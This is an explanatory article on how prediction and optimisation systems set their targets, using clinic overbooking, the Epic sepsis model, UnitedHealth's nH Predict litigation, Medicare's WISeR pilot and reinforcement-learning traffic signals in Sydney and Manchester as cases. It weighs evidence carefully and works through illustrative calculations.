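Suppose appointments last 20 minutes and two patients each have a 50% chance of attending. If they share a slot, the chance that the doctor has nobody to see falls from 50% to 25%. There is also a 25% chance that both turn up and one has to wait 20 minutes. Two patients who each attend 95% of the time would both turn up in 90% of cases, so the scheduler double-books the less reliable pair. A patient from that pair who arrives on time then waits 5 minutes on average, having been double-booked because people with similar records tend to miss appointments.

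People without reliable transport, insurance or steady work miss more appointments. Where Black patients are more likely to face these problems, a scheduler that gives overbooked slots to patients it expects to miss appointments will put more Black patients in them, even if it never uses race. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports in its release *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) that Black patients can wait 30% longer than others.

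The formula counts a minute of waiting the same for every patient, so it doesn't favour schedules that spread the delay more evenly. The researchers added another aim, minimising the racial gap in waiting time. According to the abstract of *Overbooked and Overlooked*, as reposted in The Living Library, this eliminated the gap with no significant increase in scheduling cost, in both simulated and real-world data.

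Overbooking is at least partly a conflict of interest, because the clinic saves the doctor's time by making some patients wait longer. Those patients may benefit indirectly if the clinic can see more people, but they bear most of the burden. The racial gap looks more like the result of a wrong target, since few clinics would say they wanted it and they would lose very little by removing it.

### The Epic sepsis model

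Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model to warn staff about patients at risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Unlike the cost-based score, the model was built to predict something close to what doctors wanted to know, and its main problem was that its predictions weren't very accurate.

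Researchers usually measure such models by the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found 63%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an average of 0.65.

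Part of this gap came from how Epic defined sepsis, which was by the codes that hospitals use for billing. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise definition and not one that mattered to patients. A model can accurately predict which patients will later have a sepsis code on their bill and still be poor at identifying who is becoming ill now.

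The original model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the score could rise after somebody had noticed the problem. This improves the model's measured accuracy without helping the patient. Kamran and colleagues tested the model at different stages of a hospital stay. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports that the model performed worse when they counted only its earlier predictions, the ones that could give doctors new information.

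Label problems do not fully explain the model's failures. Its accuracy varied a great deal between hospitals, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Failing to work on new patients is a plain error, separate from predicting the wrong target. The original model had both problems, and the published tests do not clearly separate their effects.

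Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company changed the type of model, adopted a clinical definition of sepsis as the label and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model in the same study. Because Epic made several changes at once, it's not possible to say how much of the improvement came from the new label.

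The new model still produces many false alarms. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and missed 40%. Only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within the next 12 hours. The threshold score ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

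The test also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count result, because the model cannot score patients reliably that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study did not measure whether the new version reduced deaths. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

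The clinical definition of sepsis also has a weakness. It requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Because medical records don't directly show what staff suspected, the researchers counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If staff neither recognised nor treated a patient's sepsis, the researchers would record the patient as not having it and count a correct alert from the model as a false alarm.

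Alerts can also affect which patients are labelled as having sepsis. A doctor who sees a warning may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can turn the patient into a confirmed case, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility and found that the rate of sepsis at each site stayed about the same after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect from the new version less likely. But the sites had already used alerts from the old model, so the stable rate doesn't rule out an effect that both versions share.

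The study found no sign that the new model worked disproportionately badly for any group by age, sex or race, but it used the same label for that check. If staff at a hospital were slower to suspect sepsis in Black patients, more of those patients would be missing from the list of confirmed cases, and the model could miss them without lowering its measured accuracy. To find out, someone would have to review the records of patients never treated for sepsis and check whether they had needed treatment.

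## What happens when a prediction sets the limit of insured care?

Older Americans who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke often need weeks of nursing or physiotherapy before they can manage at home. Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans who are over 65 or disabled, covers this expensive *post-acute care* under set conditions. About 51% of Medicare's members are in *Medicare Advantage*, according to Healthcare Dive, where a private insurer receives public money to provide their benefits. The insurer decides whether a patient meets the conditions, first when the patient asks to enter a facility and again during the stay. It has more money left over when stays are short.

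### How nH Predict estimates a stay

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that reviews post-acute care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Patients are now suing both companies. As Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) summarises their claims, the tool takes a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function and compares them with records of 6 million past patients. It then estimates how much care the patient needs and gives a target discharge date.

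UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that estimates the length of stay, how much function a patient may regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. According to the memorandum, staff can use these estimates to order safety equipment or arrange home care before the patient leaves.

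Even a good estimate can leave patients without insured care they need if it becomes the limit on coverage. Suppose ten similar patients needed 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 25 and 30 days of care, an average of 18. If the next ten patients have the same needs, predicting 18 days for each gives the correct total of 180 days. But if the insurer stops paying after day 18, four patients lose a total of 25 days of coverage, and nobody else's stay gets longer to make up for it. The insurer pays for 155 days, 14% fewer than the patients needed.

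The shortened stays could also affect later predictions. If the tool learned only from this second group, its next estimate would be 15.5 days, and a limit at that level would cut off six of the next ten patients. This feedback loop would be much slower in a database of 6 million people, and it would occur only if naviHealth adds the shortened stays to the database.

### How a staff target could turn the estimate into a limit

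The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth staff are disciplined and dismissed if they deviate from the tool's predictions, even when a patient needs more care, according to *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days.

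For an 18-day prediction, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it would allow almost no extra time for anyone who healed slowly. If it applied to the average across an employee's patients, one patient could stay longer only if others left early enough to compensate.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. Its memorandum describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict in admission reviews in May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

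According to the same memorandum, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies, though they make the final choice of date. A patient with a short predicted stay may therefore have their coverage reviewed sooner than an equally ill patient with a longer prediction. This gives the prediction some influence even if every doctor ignores it, but it doesn't show that any patient lost care they needed.

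Denial rates are only indirect evidence of nH Predict's effect. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2024 that refusals of admission to nursing facilities accelerated once naviHealth took over the reviews. UnitedHealthcare's rate more than doubled in two years. However, naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone.

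Later figures give some reason to doubt that the tool was the main cause. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of these requests in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, according to a letter to the insurer from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). If coordinators did stop using nH Predict for admissions between those dates, its removal made little difference to the refusal rate. This evidence is weak because it compares a full year with a single month, and it does not cover decisions to end a stay.

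### Where the lawsuits stand

The case against UnitedHealth takes its name from Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin. His family says the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which the family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It denies the central claims about nH Predict.

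*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* began in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on those points, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. A verdict for either side would therefore not establish whether the denied care was medically necessary.

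The *Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March 2026 requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records on how much it expected to save on post-acute care by buying naviHealth, and on how the staff who recommend how much care patients get are evaluated, paid and disciplined. These records could show whether the alleged 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

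The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The case may therefore show how managers used the predictions but not whether the predictions were accurate. The court's order did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict since November 2019, but the court has not yet approved a class. Their request for class approval is due by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). The plaintiffs propose, as one measure of damages, the amount members overpaid for plans that promised review by professionals (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026).

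Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar class action over its use of nH Predict. A third case concerns PxDx, an automated system at the insurer Cigna. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint alleges that PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. A doctor could not have read the patient's record at that speed, so the dispute is about whether anyone really reviewed the claims. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026). None of this is a finding against Humana or Cigna.

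### What the "90% error rate" measures

Many accounts of the Lokken case say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes, and is the share of appealed denials that ended in the patient's favour. It doesn't measure how far the tool's predictions were from the number of days patients needed.

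The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Suppose this means 0.2% of denials. If $a$ is the share of denials that patients appeal, $r$ the share of those appeals that succeed, and $u$ the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then the share of all denials that were wrong is

$$W = ar + (1-a)u.$$

With $a = 0.002$ and $r = 0.9$, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180, so the first term is 0.0018. Nobody knows $u$, the share of the other 99,800 denials that are wrong. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so $W$ lies between 0.18% and 99.98%.

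Patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Those with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for everyone else. But very ill patients and people without family to help may give up even when they are clearly entitled to care.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has collected better data on admissions. According to its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), 19 insurers refused 12% of requests to enter a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. For denials by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%.

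Reversal was much less common for more intensive care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives reversal rates of 43% for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. Patients appealed about a third of these denials. The table applies the formula to each set of figures, on the assumption that every reversed denial was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right.

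| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As alleged in the Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | about 33% | 43% | 14% | 81% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | about 33% | 36% | 12% | 79% |

The inspector general's data raise the lower limit considerably. On the same assumption, insurers wrongly refused at least 17% of the nursing facility requests they denied, or about 2% of all requests. But these figures do not measure nH Predict, because they cover admissions, and UnitedHealth says it had already stopped using the tool for those. Other insurers also had very high reversal rates. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials but handled only 42% of the appeals, so the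 other insurers must have reversed about 92% of theirs.

Insurers argue that a reversal does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. AHIP, an insurers' association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from a doctor. If the insurer approves the request once it has the right information, the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, but the patient still waited for care that Medicare covers. The inspector general also acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data which denials were inappropriate.

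The most useful evidence would come from a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. Independent clinicians could read the patients' records and apply Medicare's criteria without seeing the insurer's decision or the tool's prediction. A sample of 400 would estimate $u$ to within about five percentage points. The inspector general has examined individual denials before, and found that traditional Medicare would have approved some of the post-acute care that insurers denied. To test nH Predict, the sample would need to cover decisions to end a stay, because its use in those decisions is disputed.

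Better reporting would also help. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending coverage it issues to patients in nursing facilities, how long those patients had stayed, how many appealed and how many won. They also asked how often a patient who wins an appeal then receives another notice, and how soon. A patient who has to win several appeals to complete one course of treatment may eventually stop appealing, and the reversal rate alone would not show this.

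### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, seldom requires approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began testing such a requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The programme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, will run for six years. It excludes emergencies and covers a short list of treatments that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse, including spinal injections for pain, knee surgery for arthritis and skin substitutes for wounds.

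In each state, one technology company uses AI to help check requests against Medicare's existing rules. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* quotes CMS as saying that the companies receive a "percentage of the savings associated with averted wasteful, inappropriate care". CMS also says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). The payment rule rewards the companies for reducing spending, so CMS has to rely on the penalties to make them care whether the treatment was needed.

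How well that works depends on how often mistakes come to light. Suppose a company keeps 10% of the savings when it denies a \$1,000 procedure. If the denial is reversed, it loses that \$100 and pays a penalty. If 17% of denials are reversed, refusing a doubtful request is profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds about \$485. If only 0.18% are reversed, the penalty has to exceed about \$55,000 to make refusal unprofitable. These amounts are invented. CMS could also catch mistakes by checking decisions itself, without waiting for patients to appeal.

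Early evidence suggests WISeR has reduced the use of the listed treatments. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the pilot states with the rest of the country, before the launch and during the first six months of 2026. Changes that affected every state cancel out in this comparison. Spinal injections fell by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some treatments may also have been delayed until after the six months.

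Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt, a figure that comes second-hand from HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Patients behind the other 38% may still have got treatment, because doctors can correct a request and try again.

The same article reports that a manager at a urology practice in Ohio estimated that a decision takes two weeks, compared with the 72 hours the programme proposes. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had been getting spinal injections every quarter for years. This year he had to make an extra trip because of the new approval requirement, and spent ten hours on the road for one injection.

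CMS's correspondence supports some of these complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the agency for records and received about 1,800 pages. The records show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The problems included slow responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors.

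CMS says it wants to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. Its head, Mehmet Oz, said the purpose was to protect patients from treatment that "some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you". In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted to amend a spending bill to stop funding the pilot, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The vote did not end the programme by itself.

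### The case for automated review

Paying for everything that doctors order would also have drawbacks. By one estimate, Medicare spent \$5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, AHIP points to an earlier finding by the inspector general that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation hospitals \$5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. Doctors can also have a conflict of interest, because traditional Medicare pays them for each service. Unnecessary care can harm patients too, since an operation can cause complications.

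Software can also save patients time by approving straightforward requests immediately. In a January 2026 *Health Affairs* article, Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford examined insurers' and providers' growing use of AI. The subtitle mentions both "promises of efficiency" and "risks of supercharged flaws". Cohere Health, the WISeR company in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care.

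Automating approvals is safer than automating denials, since the main risk of a mistaken approval is unnecessary treatment. But faster approvals do not guarantee fewer denials. The Senate subcommittee found that a UnitedHealthcare committee had approved an "auto authorization model" after learning that it sped up reviews and increased denials. Evaluators of such a tool therefore need to track the outcome of every request, including those it passes to a person.

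The potential savings also depend on why a treatment costs so much. Traditional Medicare spent \$12.3 billion in 2024 on the services WISeR covers, including \$10.3 billion on skin substitutes, according to the health research organisation KFF. Average spending per skin substitute service had risen from about \$2,300 in 2019 to \$21,200. Medicare could cut much of that cost by paying less for each product, without anyone judging whether a particular patient needs it. The other treatments on the list, including the farmer's spinal injections, cost about \$2 billion in total.

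## Whose time do traffic signals and navigation apps save?

Two streams of traffic cannot use the same piece of road at once, so a signal that saves time for one group makes another wait. A city makes no money by keeping pedestrians at the kerb, unlike an insurer that ends a nursing stay early. Levinson (2026), in *Measuring Pedestrian Delay in Sydney from Signal Data*, compares the aims a city might have. If it minimises vehicle delay, it does not directly count the time pedestrians spend waiting. If it minimises the total delay of everyone on the road, pedestrians count, but they can still wait a long time where people in vehicles greatly outnumber them. It can also give a minute at the kerb more weight than a minute in a car.

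Navigation apps raise a related problem, because the fastest route for one driver can slow down others or send traffic past people's homes.

### How a signal chooses the next green

Engineers group the green lights that can safely be on together into *stages*, also called phases. A fixed-time signal runs through its stages in a set order, each for a set time. An adaptive signal uses sensor data to change the order or the times.

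Sydney's signals run on the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS), which many other cities also use. *A comparative study of Macroscopic Fundamental Diagrams of arterial road networks* (2011) describes a simplified version. After each cycle (one full run through the signal stages), the controller calculates a ratio that measures how fully vehicles used the green time. It lengthens the cycle by a fixed amount if the ratio is above 0.95 and shortens it if the ratio is below 0.85. In this version, a cycle can last between 44 and 130 seconds.

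Longer cycles waste less time on changeovers, so more vehicles get through, but a pedestrian who has just missed the walk signal has longer to wait for the next one. If people arrive at random and the walk signal lasts $g$ seconds in a cycle of $C$ seconds, their average wait is

$$\frac{(C-g)^2}{2C}.$$

With a 10-second walk signal, this is 21 seconds for a 60-second cycle and 50 seconds for a 120-second cycle.

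Surtrac, a traffic signal system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built for Pittsburgh, plans ahead. Cameras detect approaching vehicles, and the software groups them into platoons. It then searches for a schedule that gets the platoons through efficiently and revises it every second. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Results of a real-time, decentralized traffic signal system pilot test in Pittsburgh* (2013), each signal sets its own timing using incoming vehicle flows and the flows predicted from neighbouring signals.

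A learning controller estimates how much future reward each signal stage would bring and picks the stage with the highest estimate, rather than following a fixed rule or schedule. Its choices therefore depend heavily on the reward function.

### Thirty rewards for one junction

In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) compared 30 reward functions for an agent controlling traffic signals in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester. They calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of data from cameras at the site. The junction has four arms and four pedestrian crossings. The agent could choose a stage for north–south traffic, one for east–west traffic, or one that stopped all vehicles and let pedestrians cross.

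Once a stage had lasted for its minimum time, the agent made a new choice every 0.6 seconds. For each stage $a$ in the current situation $s$, it estimated

$$Q(s,a) = E\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.8,$$

where $r_1$ is the reward after the next decision, $r_2$ the one after that, and so on. Choosing the current stage again extended it by 0.6 seconds. The study set no limit on these extensions, so only the reward gave the agent a reason to let pedestrians cross.

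Every reward had a vehicle part and a pedestrian part:

$$R = a R^{v} + b R^{p}, \qquad a + b = 1.$$

In the delay reward, $R^{v}$ is minus the total delay of all vehicles. A car moving at half the maximum speed for 10 seconds adds 5 seconds of delay. $R^{p}$ is minus the total time that pedestrians spend waiting. Other rewards used queue lengths, average speed, or the number of people and vehicles that got through. The table shows average waits in seconds for some of them and for a conventional British controller that extends the green light when vehicles are present.

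| Reward or controller | Weight on pedestrians | Vehicles, normal demand | Pedestrians, normal demand | Vehicles, peak demand | Pedestrians, peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 50% | 6.39 | 849.52 | 8.59 | 849.52 |
| Delay | 80% | 8.39 | 46.78 | 11.52 | 78.91 |
| Delay | 95% | 7.92 | 26.21 | 11.38 | 30.30 |
| Throughput | 50% | 18.71 | 23.60 | 35.28 | 26.26 |
| Throughput | 95% | 26.28 | 101.07 | 56.39 | 130.98 |
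| Queue length | not tuned | 7.87 | 16.47 | 10.68 | 17.73 |
| Average speed | not tuned | 7.86 | 14.79 | 12.34 | 15.43 |
| Conventional controller | none | 10.62 | 38.36 | 18.73 | 51.62 |

When the reward weighted vehicle and pedestrian delay equally, vehicles had the shortest waits of any reward in the study at normal demand, but pedestrians waited 849.52 seconds on average, or over 14 minutes. This probably understates the problem, because each simulation ended after 30 minutes, while the wait on a real street would have had no obvious upper limit. Pedestrians who arrived at random and never got a walk signal would have waited 900 seconds on average by the end of the simulation. The reported average is close to that and did not change with demand. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton say that such agents served pedestrians "rarely, if ever".

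Equal weights did not treat drivers and pedestrians equally, because they applied to each group's total time. Suppose a pedestrian stage would delay ten cars by 15 seconds each and save two pedestrians 30 seconds each. It would add 150 seconds of vehicle time and save 60 seconds of pedestrian time. With a 50% weight on each, the loss is 75 and the gain is 30, so the agent keeps the cars moving. With 95% of the weight on pedestrians, the loss is 7.5 and the gain is 57, so the agent lets the pedestrians cross.

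Pedestrians who can't cross keep waiting, so the harm from ignoring them grows. But with $\gamma = 0.8$, a reward ten decisions ahead counts for only about 11% of an immediate one. The agent also received only the last 12 seconds of sensor data, which for pedestrians showed whether somebody had pressed the button. It therefore couldn't directly distinguish a 20-second wait from a 10-minute one. These limits applied to all 30 rewards, including those that worked well, so they can't be the whole explanation.

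Moving from equal weights to 95% on pedestrians added 1.5 seconds to the average vehicle wait and cut the pedestrian wait to 26 seconds. But when the reward was based on throughput, more weight on pedestrians made them wait longer. The researchers trained ten agents for each reward and scored the best one, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The average-speed reward did better for pedestrians without any tuning of $a$ and $b$. In one version it is, in effect,

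$$R = \frac{\text{average vehicle speed}}{\text{maximum speed}} - \min\left(\frac{\text{pedestrians waiting}}{p_{\max}},\, 1\right).$$

The paper has a plus sign before the pedestrian term, which would reward the agent for keeping people waiting, but the results suggest this is a misprint. Because the first term is an average, 30 cars have no more weight than three, and a kerb full of waiting pedestrians can cancel out the entire reward for moving traffic. Someone still has to choose $p_{\max}$, which acts as a weight and worked well at this junction without adjustment. If it is 5, each waiting pedestrian lowers the reward as much as slowing all the traffic by a fifth of the maximum speed.

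Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest that the difference may also arise because delay and waiting time are harder to learn from than average speed. Average speed describes a single moment, whereas delay and waiting time accumulate and depend on how long the last stage ran. Average speed is still not safe to use everywhere, since rewarding it in the motorway simulation by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt led more capable agents to stop a car on the slip road.

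According to the paper, "some of these agents" later controlled real traffic at the Manchester junction. The paper does not specify which ones, so the 849-second figure is not evidence that any pedestrian waited that long. Cabrejas Egea also worked at Vivacity Labs, which made the sensors.

### From a simulator to a street

A city that deploys an agent like this may care about effects that the simulator cannot calculate. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines this *reward gap*, along with gaps in sensing, signal control and driver behaviour. The researchers trained controllers in one simulated environment and used a second one in place of the real world.

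For the reward gap, the second environment scored each controller on a hidden objective. This changed the weights on costs that the first environment could calculate and added carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions, which it could not. Four versions of the objective emphasised efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. The researchers measured each controller's *regret*,

$$\text{regret} = R_{\text{oracle}} - R_{\text{controller}},$$

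where the oracle is a controller trained directly on the hidden objective. Controllers that moved across without any correction fell short of it.

Nobody had designed a correction for this gap, so the team built three. *Reward inference* estimates the hidden weights from trial runs and retrains the controller with them. A second method trains controllers with many combinations of weights, and a third searches for good weights step by step. All three keep the candidate that scores best on the hidden objective in the second environment.

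Of the three methods, only reward inference includes the original controller among its candidates, so only it can never do worse than leaving that controller alone. It has this guarantee because it can reject every new candidate, which does not show that it can work out what a city wants. All three methods also have to retrain in the first environment, which cannot calculate the missing costs.

Sim2Signal covers only vehicles and leaves pedestrians for later work. A city could use the same approach to learn that pedestrian waits matter, but it would have to measure those waits on the street, and many signals don't measure them.

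### Pedestrians and drivers in Sydney

SCATS records the first time somebody presses the button for a walk signal. Anyone who arrives afterwards leaves no further trace, so one person and a crowd can look the same. Levinson (2026), in *Testing Pedestrian Flow and Delay Estimation from First-Actuation Latency*, estimates the missing people from the time before the first press, since people arrive sooner at a busy corner than at a quiet one. The estimated arrival rate is

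$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{cycles with a press}}{\text{total time spent waiting for a first press}}.$$

Suppose people press the button in 30 of 40 cycles, after 20 seconds on average, and nobody presses it in the other ten, which last 60 seconds each. That is 30 presses in 1,200 seconds, or 90 an hour. Because some people arrive in groups and others never press the button, Levinson multiplies this rate by about 2.2, which gives roughly 200 people an hour. He calculated this factor by comparing his estimates with pedestrian counts. When he tested the method on crossings he had not used to calculate the factor, it was off by 22% to 24% on average.

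Levinson (2026), in *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?*, applied these estimates to 168 Sydney intersections. If everyone waited for the walk signal, pedestrians would wait an average of 39.8 seconds per crossing, compared with 10.4 seconds for each vehicle. Allowing for people who cross early reduces the pedestrian figure to 29.8 seconds, though some of them save that time by crossing against the signal. Under full compliance, the average pedestrian wait was 2.7 to 4.8 times the vehicle delay, depending on the calibration, so errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

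About 14 vehicles pass through these intersections for every pedestrian who crosses. Delaying each vehicle by one second therefore adds as much total waiting time as cutting each pedestrian's wait by 14 seconds removes, even if every vehicle carries only its driver. An operator could minimise total delay and still leave pedestrians waiting much longer than drivers.

Levinson also modelled a change in timing that aimed to show the walk signal within 30 seconds of the first press. The model kept the minimum lengths of earlier stages, so it could not always meet the target. Across 95 intersections, the change saved 440 hours of pedestrian time and added 886 hours of vehicle time. With 1.2 people in each vehicle, the added delay comes to about 1,063 person-hours. If $w$ is the value of a pedestrian's minute relative to a vehicle occupant's, the change is worthwhile when

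$$440\,w > 886 \times 1.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > 2.42.$$

In a separate seven-day test at 35 intersections, the break-even weight was 2.22.

Levinson would count pedestrian time more heavily, partly because pedestrians breathe the air of a busy road and risk being hit by a vehicle, while car passengers sit in climate-controlled comfort. Whether this justifies a weight of 2.42 is a value judgement. In The Conversation's *How traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking*, he had called for signal algorithms to give pedestrian time "equal or greater weight". Equal weight would not justify this change across all 95 intersections.

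At 29 of the intersections, however, the change saved time for both pedestrians and vehicles, because an earlier walk signal can also give some traffic an earlier green. The city could make the change there without deciding whose time matters more. To justify it at the other 66, the city would have to weight pedestrian time by more than 2.42, because those intersections account for all the added vehicle delay but only part of the pedestrian savings.

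All these results assume that the number of people walking and driving stays the same. If shorter waits encouraged more people to walk, or longer delays discouraged some from driving, the balance would probably shift in favour of the change.

SCATS explains only part of the gap between pedestrians and vehicles. It lengthens its cycles when vehicle traffic is heavy, but engineers set the limits. On 7 January 2018, Transport for NSW, the state agency that runs the signals, cut the maximum cycle in the core of central Sydney from 110 seconds to 90. *Green Lights More Often*, an account of official documents by the advocacy group Better Streets, reports that pedestrian waits fell by at least 18%, and by up to 40% on some streets. The formula for random arrivals predicts a 22% fall with a 10-second walk signal. SCATS was running before and after the change, so human settings alone can make a large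 difference.

Levinson's records date from after this change. Levinson (2026), in *Estimating Pedestrian Flows and Signal Delay from Sydney Traffic-Signal Event Histories*, bases the same estimates of 39.8 and 29.8 seconds on a single day, 18 September 2018, so they may not describe Sydney today. Because he did not test another control system under the same settings, his data cannot show how much of the gap is due to SCATS itself.

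Seattle also changed settings rather than replacing its system. Its transport department set target and maximum cycle lengths for different types of street, and began reprogramming many signals to show a walk signal with every green, whether or not anyone had pressed the button (SDOT, 2021). Campaigners had complained that signals could skip the walk signal entirely, and The Urbanist reports that the department had said it was willing to prevent this.

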